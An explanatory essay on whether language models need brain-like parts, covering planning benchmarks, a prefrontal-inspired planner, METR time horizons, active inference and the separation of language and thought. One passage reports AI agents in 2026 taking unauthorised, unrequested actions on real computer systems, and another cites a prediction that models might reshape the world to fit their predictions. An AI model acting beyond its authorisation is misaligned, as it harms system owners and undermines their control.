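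Early results also suggested that the weakness might be easy to fix. A prompt to reason step by step raised GPT-4's score on one kind of shortcut puzzle from 0.56 to 1.00, but it did not help when the shortcut involved teleportation. Instructions to search the layout systematically helped on some puzzles but not others.

The paper's discussion has a passage headed "LLMs need a hippocampus and prefrontal cortex" (LLMs are large language models). Taken literally, the heading makes brain-like parts a requirement. The text beneath it proposes only that practical applications "may benefit" from added memory, planning and control, which might correct the failures. This is a version of the milder claim that brains contain useful ideas for AI. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval*, has the subtitle "No Emergent Planning". The idea that AI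 needs brain-like parts was already in circulation, since O'Reilly had co-written a 2020 paper called "Deep learning needs a prefrontal cortex".

### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Momennejad then helped build such an addition. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) described a planner made of six modules, each using GPT-4 with its own instructions and up to three worked examples. One module sets an intermediate goal and another proposes moves. A third rejects moves that break the rules and returns a description of the problem to the module that proposed them. Two more predict the result of a move and estimate how far that result is from the goal, and the last checks whether the system has reached the goal.

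Mondal and colleagues matched the modules to parts of the prefrontal cortex. They compared the monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts, and the two forecasting modules to the orbitofrontal cortex. The modules that set goals and check whether the system has reached them correspond to the frontmost part of the region.

The planner solved every puzzle that involved finding the best route to the larger of two rewards. On Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, it solved nearly seven times as many three-disk problems as GPT-4 alone. The team had rewritten the game so that GPT-4 could not solve it by recalling the usual solution. The success rate rose from 7 to 24 per cent on delivery problems, in which trucks and aeroplanes carry goods between cities, and from 0.2 to 27.4 per cent on a disguised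 block-stacking task. GPT-4 with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning solved 17 and 10.6 per cent of these two sets of problems, so better prompting alone accounted for part of the gain.

The monitor was the most important part of the planner. Without it, 31 per cent of the planner's moves on Tower of Hanoi broke the rules, whereas removing other parts led to no illegal moves. GPT-4 could evidently recognise many bad moves that it would otherwise have made. The test closest to the experiments on cognitive maps used puzzles where the reward changed, and on these the planner did no better than GPT-4 with a few worked examples.

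Extra structure helped a 2023 model to plan, but these results give less support to the view that the structure had to come from the brain. Mondal and colleagues also drew on reinforcement learning and on search methods from the 1950s, and they added the monitor because language models tend to break rules. The modules were copies of one general-purpose network, whereas the regions of the prefrontal cortex differ from one another.

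### PlanBench and the arrival of reasoning models

The disguised block-stacking task came from PlanBench, a set of tests by computer scientists at Arizona State University who also doubted language models' ability to plan. In its main task, Blocksworld, a model has to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same problems but gives the actions and objects unrelated names. A system that works from the stated rules should do equally well on both.

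*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 solved about 34 per cent of 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks, while the best model of the older kind solved 62.6 per cent. No model of that kind reached 5 per cent on the disguised version, which suggested that they relied heavily on familiar words.

They also tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings of letters as names. But it solved only 23.6 per cent of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, even with ordinary names. When the goal was impossible, o1 correctly identified this in 27 per cent of cases and produced a full but useless plan in 54 per cent. Fast Downward,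 a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a tenth of a second per problem. The researchers' earlier report on these tests was titled *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where LRM stands for large reasoning model.

Later models did much better on much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new problems in eight areas, including block-stacking, transport and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 moves. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each model solved, including newer models tested in a revised version of the paper.

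| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner, had won a section of the 2023 international planning competition, so this was a demanding comparison. But the models' results varied by area. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one area, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

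Gemini's written reasoning shows that, even with random names, it often recognised Sokoban and three other areas from their structure alone, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training. But it never recognised the remaining four areas, and it solved only seven fewer problems there than with ordinary names, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

The conventional planners needed far less computation, since each used a single processor core for at most half an hour. A valid plan of any length counted, and conventional programs keep a clear lead at finding the shortest plan. That lead matters to engineers choosing a planner, but people rarely find the shortest plan for a problem of this size either.

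### Maps and plans inside the network

A model could produce a correct plan without anything like a cognitive map, so some researchers have looked for one inside the network. There was reason to think a transformer might have one even before CogEval. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that a slightly modified transformer develops units that behave like place and grid cells, and that its mathematics closely resembles that of existing models of the hippocampus. Those models use a signal for an animal's current position to retrieve what the animal met there before. Attention can do the same by comparing the current position with stored ones and retrieving what goes with the best matches. The modified transformer worked out its position from movements, whereas a language model uses the order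 of the words.

This weakens the argument that transformers lack anything like a hippocampus and therefore need one. It does not show that language models contain maps, since this transformer had learned about spaces, not text. The three researchers based the link to the brain on the mathematics and did not claim that similar-looking units were enough to establish it.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) examined 11 language models in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. In a typical prompt, they told the model that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then asked how Alice and Carol were related. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually answered such questions correctly, even with made-up names.

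To find out how the models stored these facts, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read about a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the activity for "Beth" in the first family with the activity for "Eve" from the second. If the model had stored "daughter of Daisy" as part of its activity for Eve, it should have gone on treating Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family. Further tests indicated that the activity was roughly a sum of two parts:

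*activity ≈ name + role*

The role stays the same when the name changes, so a model can apply a familiar structure to people it has not encountered before. Many theories of cognitive maps in the brain also separate structure from specific content. However, the models mostly stored each relationship as a separate link and combined links when a question required it. They did not seem to place everyone in one coordinate system, although the comparison with grid cells might suggest that they would. This fits CogEval's finding that models could have information about every connection and still fail to find a route, although Qin and colleagues used only two links at a time.

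There is also evidence that models prepare for words they have not yet written. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a rhyming couplet the model wrote, whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active inside it, and it then wrote a line that led to "rabbit".

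*What's the Plan?* (2026) reports similar internal mechanisms in other models. In its tests on many models, altering a model's internal activity changed which rhyme it produced, so the early signs of a rhyme are unlikely to be merely a by-product. A model that produces one word at a time can therefore aim for a later one.

However, planning a journey requires looking much further ahead than choosing a rhyme a few words in advance. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) notes that studies have mostly found this short-range kind of planning while models generate text. The long plans in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues probably depend more on reasoning that the model writes out than on such hidden planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random.

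### Tasks that take people hours

Planning puzzles give all the rules and the goal at the start. In ordinary work, people also have to discover problems along the way and change course. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how well models perform on longer tasks in software, machine learning and computer security.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time. The length is how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model runs. METR times people on the tasks, lets the model attempt each one several times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, *h* the time horizon and *k* a number that sets how steeply success falls, the curve has the form

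*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)*

With *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1, the model would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for successive models:

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
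| o1 (2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes 16 hours as the upper edge of what the tests could measure. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks because the best models fail too few of them to show their limit. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

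Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth less impressive than it looks, but doesn't affect the later growth.

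METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to improvements in reliability, recovery from mistakes, reasoning and tool use. Recovery from mistakes is close to what Mondal and colleagues wanted from their monitor. A model that kept inventing connections or going in circles, as GPT-4 did in 2023, would be very unlikely to complete a day's programming work.

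The tasks are tidier than most jobs, however, because each is self-contained and a program can usually check the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's figures suggest. METR found a similar weakness using longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on checkable tasks was still exponential. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

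### Better training or added parts

The models that plan well differ from those in CogEval in two main ways. Developers have trained them to reason at length before they answer, and often run them inside a scaffold, a program that gives them tools and feeds the results back to them. A scaffold is an added component, but reasoning training changes the weights of the same network. If the training explains the better planning, later models contradicted the claim that language models need a prefrontal cortex, but if the scaffold explains it, the added component met that need.

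Results from Corrêa and colleagues contradict the claim, taken literally, for problems that a text fully describes. They gave the models no tools or scaffold, and the best model still matched a prize-winning planner. Google and OpenAI do not fully disclose how their systems work, so a sceptic could suspect a hidden planning module. That suspicion is harder to sustain for DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public and which solved 157 of the 360 problems without a separate planner.

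Written reasoning lets a model propose a move, detect an error and try something else, much as the modules in Mondal and colleagues' planner did together. A defender might therefore argue that this reasoning is the missing part, and the similarity suggests that those researchers had identified useful functions. But a single network both writes and reads the text, and it learned to do so through reward. If that counts as having a prefrontal cortex, the claim no longer restricts how a machine has to be built.

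The label "met by an added component" fits better for work that takes people hours. METR ran its models in scaffolds, and its time horizons measure the model and scaffold together. Files and tools also provide some of the memory that Momennejad and colleagues wanted from an artificial hippocampus. They were right to suggest, cautiously, that applications might benefit from such additions.

The poor results on designing tests and judging arguments do not show that the stronger claim was right. CogEval's puzzles gave the models a goal, whereas designing a useful test requires deciding what is worth finding out. The prefrontal cortex may well be important for that decision in people, but a neuroscientist who expects language models to keep failing at it because they lack one would be making a new forecast.

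## Active inference and the charge that language models are passive, from 2023

While Momennejad and her colleagues looked for parts that language models lacked, a group that included Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, objected to how the models had learned. They argued that an animal learns how the world works by acting on it, whereas a language model takes in text that people have written. The objection comes from active inference, Friston's theory of how organisms perceive and act.

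### From predictive processing to active inference

Active inference grew out of predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. According to *Narrative as active inference*, the brain then has to process only the prediction errors, the differences between the input it expected and the input it received. For example, someone climbing familiar stairs in the dark pays little attention to the steps until one is missing. The brain also uses the errors to improve its generative model, an internal model of what causes its sensations.

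In active inference, perception and action both reduce error. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* explains that an agent can change its beliefs to fit its sensations, or act so that its sensations fit its beliefs. A person who expects a warm shower but feels cold water can conclude that the boiler is off, or can turn the tap. *A tale of two densities* argues that researchers who conflate the two theories misunderstand the role of generative models in Friston's.

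Friston measures the mismatch with a quantity known as variational free energy. If *s* is a hidden state of the world, *o* an observation and *q(s)* the agent's belief about the state, then

*F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s)/p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o|s)*

The first sum is the divergence between the belief and the prior *p(s)*, which measures how far the agent has moved from what it thought beforehand. The second is the expected log-likelihood, which rises as the belief makes the observation more probable. *F* is therefore low only when the belief explains the observation without moving further from the prior than necessary.

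Suppose a woman hears a rattle from the kitchen, and the hidden state is whether her cat is in there. Before the rattle, she put the chance of that at 20 per cent. The chance of a rattle is 80 per cent if the cat is there and 10 per cent if it isn't.

| Her belief that the cat is there | Divergence from the prior | Minus expected log-likelihood | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
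| 67% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.83 |

The best belief is 67 per cent, which is also what Bayes's rule gives. No belief can bring the free energy below 1.43, because the rattle was unlikely (its overall probability was 0.24, and −ln 0.24 = 1.43). She can lower it further only by changing what she hears. If she chases the cat out and the rattling stops, the minimum falls to 0.27, because silence has a probability of 0.76 in her model.

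An agent that is planning does not yet know what it will observe, so it compares plans by their expected free energy:

*G = −(expected utility + expected information gain)*

A plan has higher utility the more likely it is to lead to states the agent prefers, and its information gain is how much the agent would learn by following it. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* calls these two terms pragmatic and epistemic value. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *G*.

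Suppose an animal can go to a familiar feeding place, which has a utility of −0.5 and where it has nothing left to learn, or to a new one with a utility of −0.9. (Utilities are negative here because they are logarithms of probabilities.) If visiting the new place would show which of two equally likely possibilities is true, the information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. *G* is then lower for the new place (0.21) than for the familiar one (0.5), so the animal explores. Once it has learned the answer, the information gain drops to zero, and the animal returns to the familiar place unless it has found something better.

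The theory also treats preferences as a kind of expectation. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) describes an agent that assumes it has reached its goal and infers which actions would most probably have led there, rather than working out what it must do to reach the goal.

### The case against passive learning

Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and two colleagues applied this theory to AI in *Generating meaning*, which appeared online in 2023 and in print in 2024. They observed that brains and generative AI both rely on generative models but acquire them differently. An organism's model has to predict how the organism's actions will change what it senses, so the organism keeps testing the model. The paper calls this testing essential to genuine understanding. Its highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future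 direction* (2024), add that acting gives organisms "a sense of mattering" and suggest that future AI might learn through embodied engagement with the world before, or instead of, passive training.

The philosopher Andy Clark, one of the co-authors, explained the idea to a wider audience in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). He wrote that he usually sees his cat and his furniture together, although neither causes the other, while treading on the cat's tail does cause a wail and a scratch. A creature that acts can learn the difference, but a language model gets only a "verbal fossil trail" of what people did and what happened next. Clark compared this to having the records of every past experiment without being able to run a new one.

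The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a reader can learn what causes what from records of good experiments. Most people know that smoking causes cancer without having done the research themselves. A reader who cannot experiment is worse off only when the records are wrong or don't cover the question.

*Generating meaning* makes a claim about understanding that is not testable as stated, because the paper names no task that requires genuine understanding. It accepts that generative AI has achieved "remarkable performance", so good answers would not refute the claim. If a model answered every question about cats correctly, a defender could still say that it lacked genuine understanding.

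A later article by Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), clarifies what the group means by agency. They wrote that an organism has a model of its own body and self, which lets it distinguish what it did from what just happened. They added that it strives to keep itself intact, and that this determines what is good or bad for it. They wrote that language models have no intentions and cannot choose what to read or ignore. Like Damasio's account of bodily needs, this is a claim about whose goals a system pursues.

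The same article comes closest to a forecast about performance when it argues that a system that learns only from human data and cannot experiment "cannot exceed the bounds of its training data or uncover novel insights". Its three authors hedged this, saying that such data "may" impose a ceiling and that agency might be unnecessary with enough varied data. They also conceded that for many practical purposes it may not matter whether a robot that cleans a house understands anything.

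### The reply that language models already act

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, answered the charge with von Stengel and Leventov in *Predictive Minds* (2023), before the 2024 paper reached print. They argued that passivity is a matter of degree. In their view, a language model's output is its action, because it changes the world. People carry out plans a chatbot has suggested, other programs take the model's text as input, and some of the text ends up on web pages. Later models train on those pages, so the effects eventually return as something like a sensation.

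The feedback loop was slow because developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and few of a model's effects fed back into training. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons. They named three routes, from loosest to tightest: model output that ends up in later training data, fine-tuning on conversations with users, and continuous updating of the weights during use.

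This reply stretches the word "action". A dictionary also changes how people write, and later dictionaries record the change, but nobody would say the dictionary acts. In active inference, an agent chooses an action because of what it expects to sense afterwards. A model that has only learned to continue human text doesn't choose its words for their effect on next year's web pages.

The paper's better argument uses Friston's theory to counter pessimism about language models. If reducing prediction error is enough for a brain to build a rich model of the world, then a large network that learns to predict text should build one too, because text describes the world. Kulveit and colleagues cited early evidence that language models do this. They compared the training data to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. A listener would have trouble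 telling fact from fantasy, which may be one reason language models make things up.

They also predicted that a tighter loop would make models more self-aware. A person watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand, and a model that saw the results of its output might similarly learn which parts of its input it had caused. More worryingly, they thought such a model might start changing the world to match its predictions, even if nobody had tried to make it more like an agent. They did not test either prediction.

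### What kind of agent a language model is

In *Transforming Agency*, the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024) start from a definition of agency under which an agent has to produce and maintain itself, set its own norms and be the source of what it does. Their example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium makes its own membrane and chemistry, which determine that sugar is good for it and poison bad, and it moves accordingly.

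A language model does not make or maintain itself, and its developers choose the error that training reduces. It also does nothing until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros treat this passivity as a matter of degree, because the model's own text becomes part of its input, and added memory and tools let it determine more of what happens next. They conclude that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", a "library-that-talks". It can carry out long and complicated operations without supervision, and these resemble purposeful behaviour because the people who wrote the training text had purposes.

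This verdict depends on how the system came about and what keeps it going, so better performance could not overturn it. The two philosophers leave open whether such systems can work as if they were agents. Their one claim about behaviour is that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. This is false of reasoning models, which often notice and correct errors in the middle of a solution.

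Others think a machine could meet a similar standard. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that minimising expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own. But the paper acknowledges the objection that such a program might only model autonomy, as a simulated storm only models a storm.

### Models that learn from their own attempts

The charge of passivity fits pretraining, in which a model's output doesn't affect what text it sees next. It fits reinforcement learning less well. A model training on programming tasks can write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Its choices determine what it sees next, and the results come back within seconds. Once deployed, a model with a search tool also chooses which pages to open.

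Such models can also test and improve their own model of a world, which Clark thought the AIs of early 2024 could not do. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games played on a 64-by-64 grid. One agent plays and reports its hypotheses about the game's objects, actions and aim. Another writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and revises it when a prediction fails. This is the loop that active inference describes, although the system seeks to learn because its developers instructed it to, and it stores what it learns in a file rather than in the network's weights.

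In systems like this, an added component meets the objection that AI cannot experiment. Clark had already written that an AI that sent responses into the world and learned from their effects would come closer to the grip living beings have on their world, though it would still lack bodily needs and a shared culture.

The success of reinforcement learning also gives the critics some support. Reasoning models, which learn from the results of their own attempts, plan far better than earlier language models, as one would expect if such learning matters. But they made those attempts largely in mathematics and programming, with no body and nothing at stake, so interaction seems to help even when it isn't embodied. Pezzulo and colleagues accepted in their 2025 article that software can learn this way, and gave the example of a digital sports coach that learns which advice works.

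The possible ceiling on learning from human data is hard to test now, because developers no longer build the leading models from such data alone. The 2025 article also warned that learning by trial and error works well where success is easy to measure, as in games, but that current methods were unlikely to extend easily to messier settings. That warning still stands, and METR's finding that models progress quickly on checkable tasks and do poorly on open-ended ones is consistent with it.

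In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. They chose steps that nobody had asked for in order to get a result, which is goal-directed behaviour and makes "passive" a poor description of these systems. It does not show agency in Friston's sense, which depends on whether the result matters to the system itself. The agents' goals came from their training and their assigned tasks, and failure would not have threatened their existence. A system can still harm a computer's owner while pursuing a goal that is not its own.

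### AXIOM and other active-inference systems

Supporters of active inference have also built AI systems. The best known come from VERSES, a Canadian company that says Friston is its chief scientist. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) lists the company's research laboratory among his affiliations. He therefore has a commercial interest in the view that language models are on the wrong path. That does not make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to want outside evidence for the company's results.

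VERSES called on OpenAI to invoke the "assist clause" in its charter, a promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and start helping it. VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* defends the appeal by arguing that active inference at scale looks like a very promising route to the abilities people associate with AGI.

The company's main evidence is a program, described in *AXIOM* (2025), that learns simple video games without a neural network or backpropagation. One part groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third learns simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns which motion follows when objects meet. If nothing in the model explains a new event, the program adds a component for it, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant components. It plans by simulating sequences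 of actions and choosing the one with the lowest expected free energy.

The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games, with 10,000 steps per game. They compared it with BBF and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, two neural-network systems that learn from relatively little play. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs (higher is better).

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
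|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and came last in two others, Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes it as equal or better in every game. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. The rivals seemed to have learned nothing in some games after 10,000 steps, but they improved in those games with more training.

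The last column is awkward for the theory because AXIOM scored higher without information gain in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Information gain is the part of expected free energy that favors learning, and it distinguishes the theory's approach from simply seeking reward. According to the paper, curiosity sometimes led the program into situations that were informative but hurt its score. Curiosity might improve the overall score in a longer game, but most of AXIOM's advantage in this test must have come from other parts of the program.

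One likely source of AXIOM's data efficiency is the researchers' built-in assumptions that a scene consists of objects and that these move smoothly and seldom interact. This is true of the single-coloured shapes in the games, and VERSES (2025) says in its newsletter that it developed the benchmark itself. In the paper, the researchers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they leave more complex games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work. AXIOM is therefore better evidence for Marcus's and Zador's view that innate structure saves data than for Friston's view that agents must learn by acting, since BBF and DreamerV3 also learned by acting.

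VERSES (2025) announced in a press release that AXIOM was up to 60 per cent better than DreamerV3 and learned 39 times faster. The newsletter shows that 39 is the ratio of their computing times, about 10 minutes for AXIOM and about 370 for DreamerV3. AXIOM needed 3,175 steps to learn and DreamerV3 needed 24,207, less than eight times as many.

An outside firm, Soothsayer Analytics (2025), examined AXIOM's theory and its performance against DreamerV3, and VERSES says the firm validated its claims. Such a check can catch measurement errors, but it can't show how AXIOM would do on games VERSES didn't design. A result on someone else's benchmark would be more informative. VERSES's *Active Inference Research* lists one in robotics, on Meta's Habitat benchmark, where the company says its system outperformed others without any pretraining.

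AXIOM supports the mild claim that ideas about the brain can improve AI, at least where data is scarce and the environment is simple. It has no more at stake than a language model does, because it plays for points that its designers chose. Active-inference systems also still handle a far narrower range of tasks than language models do. *JAXbounce* (October 2026) introduced a benchmark for them based on a game like Pong, and left more efficient plan search to future work.

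## The separation of language and thought in the brain, from 2023

Friston's group objected to how language models learn, while Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and several colleagues questioned how much a machine can learn from language at all. In the human brain, language and reasoning depend on different regions, and a person can lose one ability and keep the other. A machine trained to predict words might therefore become fluent without learning to think.

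### The language network

Fedorenko studies a set of connected brain areas called the language network, which lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and is active when people understand or produce language. Researchers locate it in each volunteer with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The network responds strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to made-up words such as "blunker", so it seems to handle both grammar and word meanings.

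*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) gathered the evidence that we do not use the brain's language network to think. Part of that evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke. Some of them have lost both vocabulary and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems, reason logically, plan, find their way about and work out what another person believes.

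Brain scans of healthy people support this. The language network shows little activity while people do arithmetic or logic, hold things in working memory or think about other people's thoughts. It also shows little activity when they read computer code, which is more surprising because code has words and a grammar. Mathematics, logic and code instead engage the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult tasks. A third network, the theory of mind network, is active when people think about what others believe or want.

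Language can also stay largely intact when thinking is impaired. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but near-typical language, and some people with brain damage speak normally but reason badly. Without these cases, the evidence from aphasia patients might only show that thinking survives damage better than language does.

All this is good evidence about adults, but weaker evidence about how people learn to think, since a child might need language to build abilities that later work without it. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes this objection, and adds that language might influence many kinds of thought that nobody tests in people with aphasia. Fedorenko and her co-authors point to deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, some of whom grow up for years with almost no language. Such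 people can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some of their reasoning develops late. The linguist Jeffrey Watumull rejects this separation of language and thought entirely, arguing in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself.

The question about children matters more for AI, because a model in training is more like a child who is still learning than like an adult who lost language after learning to think.

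### Formal and functional competence

Fedorenko's 2024 paper is about people, but she had already applied the same evidence to machines with Mahowald, Blank and colleagues in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023, revised April 2024). They distinguish two kinds of skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowing what is correct in a language, for example that the verb is plural in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional linguistic competence is using language to get things done in the world, such as telling a 15-year-old that she can't go to a bar. This takes knowledge and reasoning as well as grammar.

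Mahowald and colleagues believed that people often confuse language with thought, wrongly assuming that a fluent machine must be able to think, or that one that reasons badly must be a poor model of language. By their account, grammatical output had appeared with GPT-2 in 2019, which overturned a long-standing claim that nobody could learn such grammar from the statistics of text alone. Models had since almost reached human level in the formal skills of English, but their functional skills were much patchier.

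| Functional skill | Where the brain does it | A failure they reported in models |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | Multiple demand network | GPT-4 handled arithmetic with small numbers but not with large ones |
| World knowledge | Areas that semantic dementia damages while speech survives | Different answers to the same question in different words |
| Keeping track of a situation | Default network, which follows stories with or without words | "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." |
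| Social reasoning | Theory of mind network | Below-chance scores on altered tests of false belief |

In a test of false belief, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the model has to say where the absent character will look for it. Some models seemed to have mastered this. When researchers added simple controls, such as telling the absent character about the move, the models did worse than chance.

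Mahowald and colleagues concluded that predicting words "alone appears insufficient" for functional competence. They suggested that successful models "will need to be *modular*", with separate mechanisms for language and for thought, as in the brain. Engineers could build the modules in, or training could produce them inside a single network.

They took the moderate position that models would probably need more than word prediction and would probably benefit from a division of labour. They wrote that functional competence was not out of reach for models based on language, which could in principle learn a good deal of it from text because text contains so much of what people know. They also accepted that a system without modules could in theory behave just as well. Their claim about word prediction partly described existing practice, since by the time of the revision developers were already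 training models on people's ratings of their answers and connecting them to calculators and other programs.

### The stronger version

Nancy Kanwisher, another MIT neuroscientist and one of Mahowald's co-authors, was blunter in an interview with Musser for *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* (2024). "We shouldn't expect them to be able to think," she said of language models. "They're language processors." Scientific American also reports that she compared the brain to a Swiss Army knife, on which a language model would be a really great corkscrew. The comparison leaves out the paper's concession that a model can learn things other than language from text.

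Benjamin Riley went further in an essay for The Verge in November 2025. He argued that human thinking is largely independent of language, so there is little reason to believe that improving language models will produce intelligence that equals or surpasses ours. Landymore quotes his conclusion in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* that AI might remix our knowledge in interesting ways but will be "forever trapped in the vocabulary we've encoded in our data". Riley relied on the 2024 paper by Fedorenko and her co-authors, but he is not a neuroscientist. According to NEPC's *Benjamin Riley*, he has a law degree, served as a deputy attorney general in California and founded an education non-profit.

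### From brains to networks

Riley's argument assumes that a language model is limited to what the brain's language network does, and the neuroscience does not show this. Brain scans show which part of a brain does a job when several parts are available to do it. The language network does not have to do arithmetic because other parts of the brain can. A language model has no other network to rely on, so if arithmetic helps it predict the next word, training will push its weights towards doing arithmetic.

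A training text might read "the shop sold 17 boxes of 24 eggs, which makes". Grammar is enough to predict that a number comes next, but working out that it is 408 takes multiplication. Much text is like this, because the people who wrote it used more than their brain's language network. Predicting the end of a detective story or the next line of a proof would be easier for a system that could follow the reasoning. This does not guarantee that a model will learn to reason, since it can also reduce its errors in simpler ways, such as memorising common sums. GPT-4's trouble with large numbers suggests that early models often did so. But training a model on language does not necessarily limit it to what the language network does.

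Some evidence suggests that language models resemble the brain's language network. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf, Fedorenko, Kanwisher and others compared 43 language models with recordings from people's brains. The better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its internal activity predicted activity in the language network. Scores on other language tasks showed no such relationship. In brain responses to sentences, the best models explained nearly all the variation that any model could have explained.

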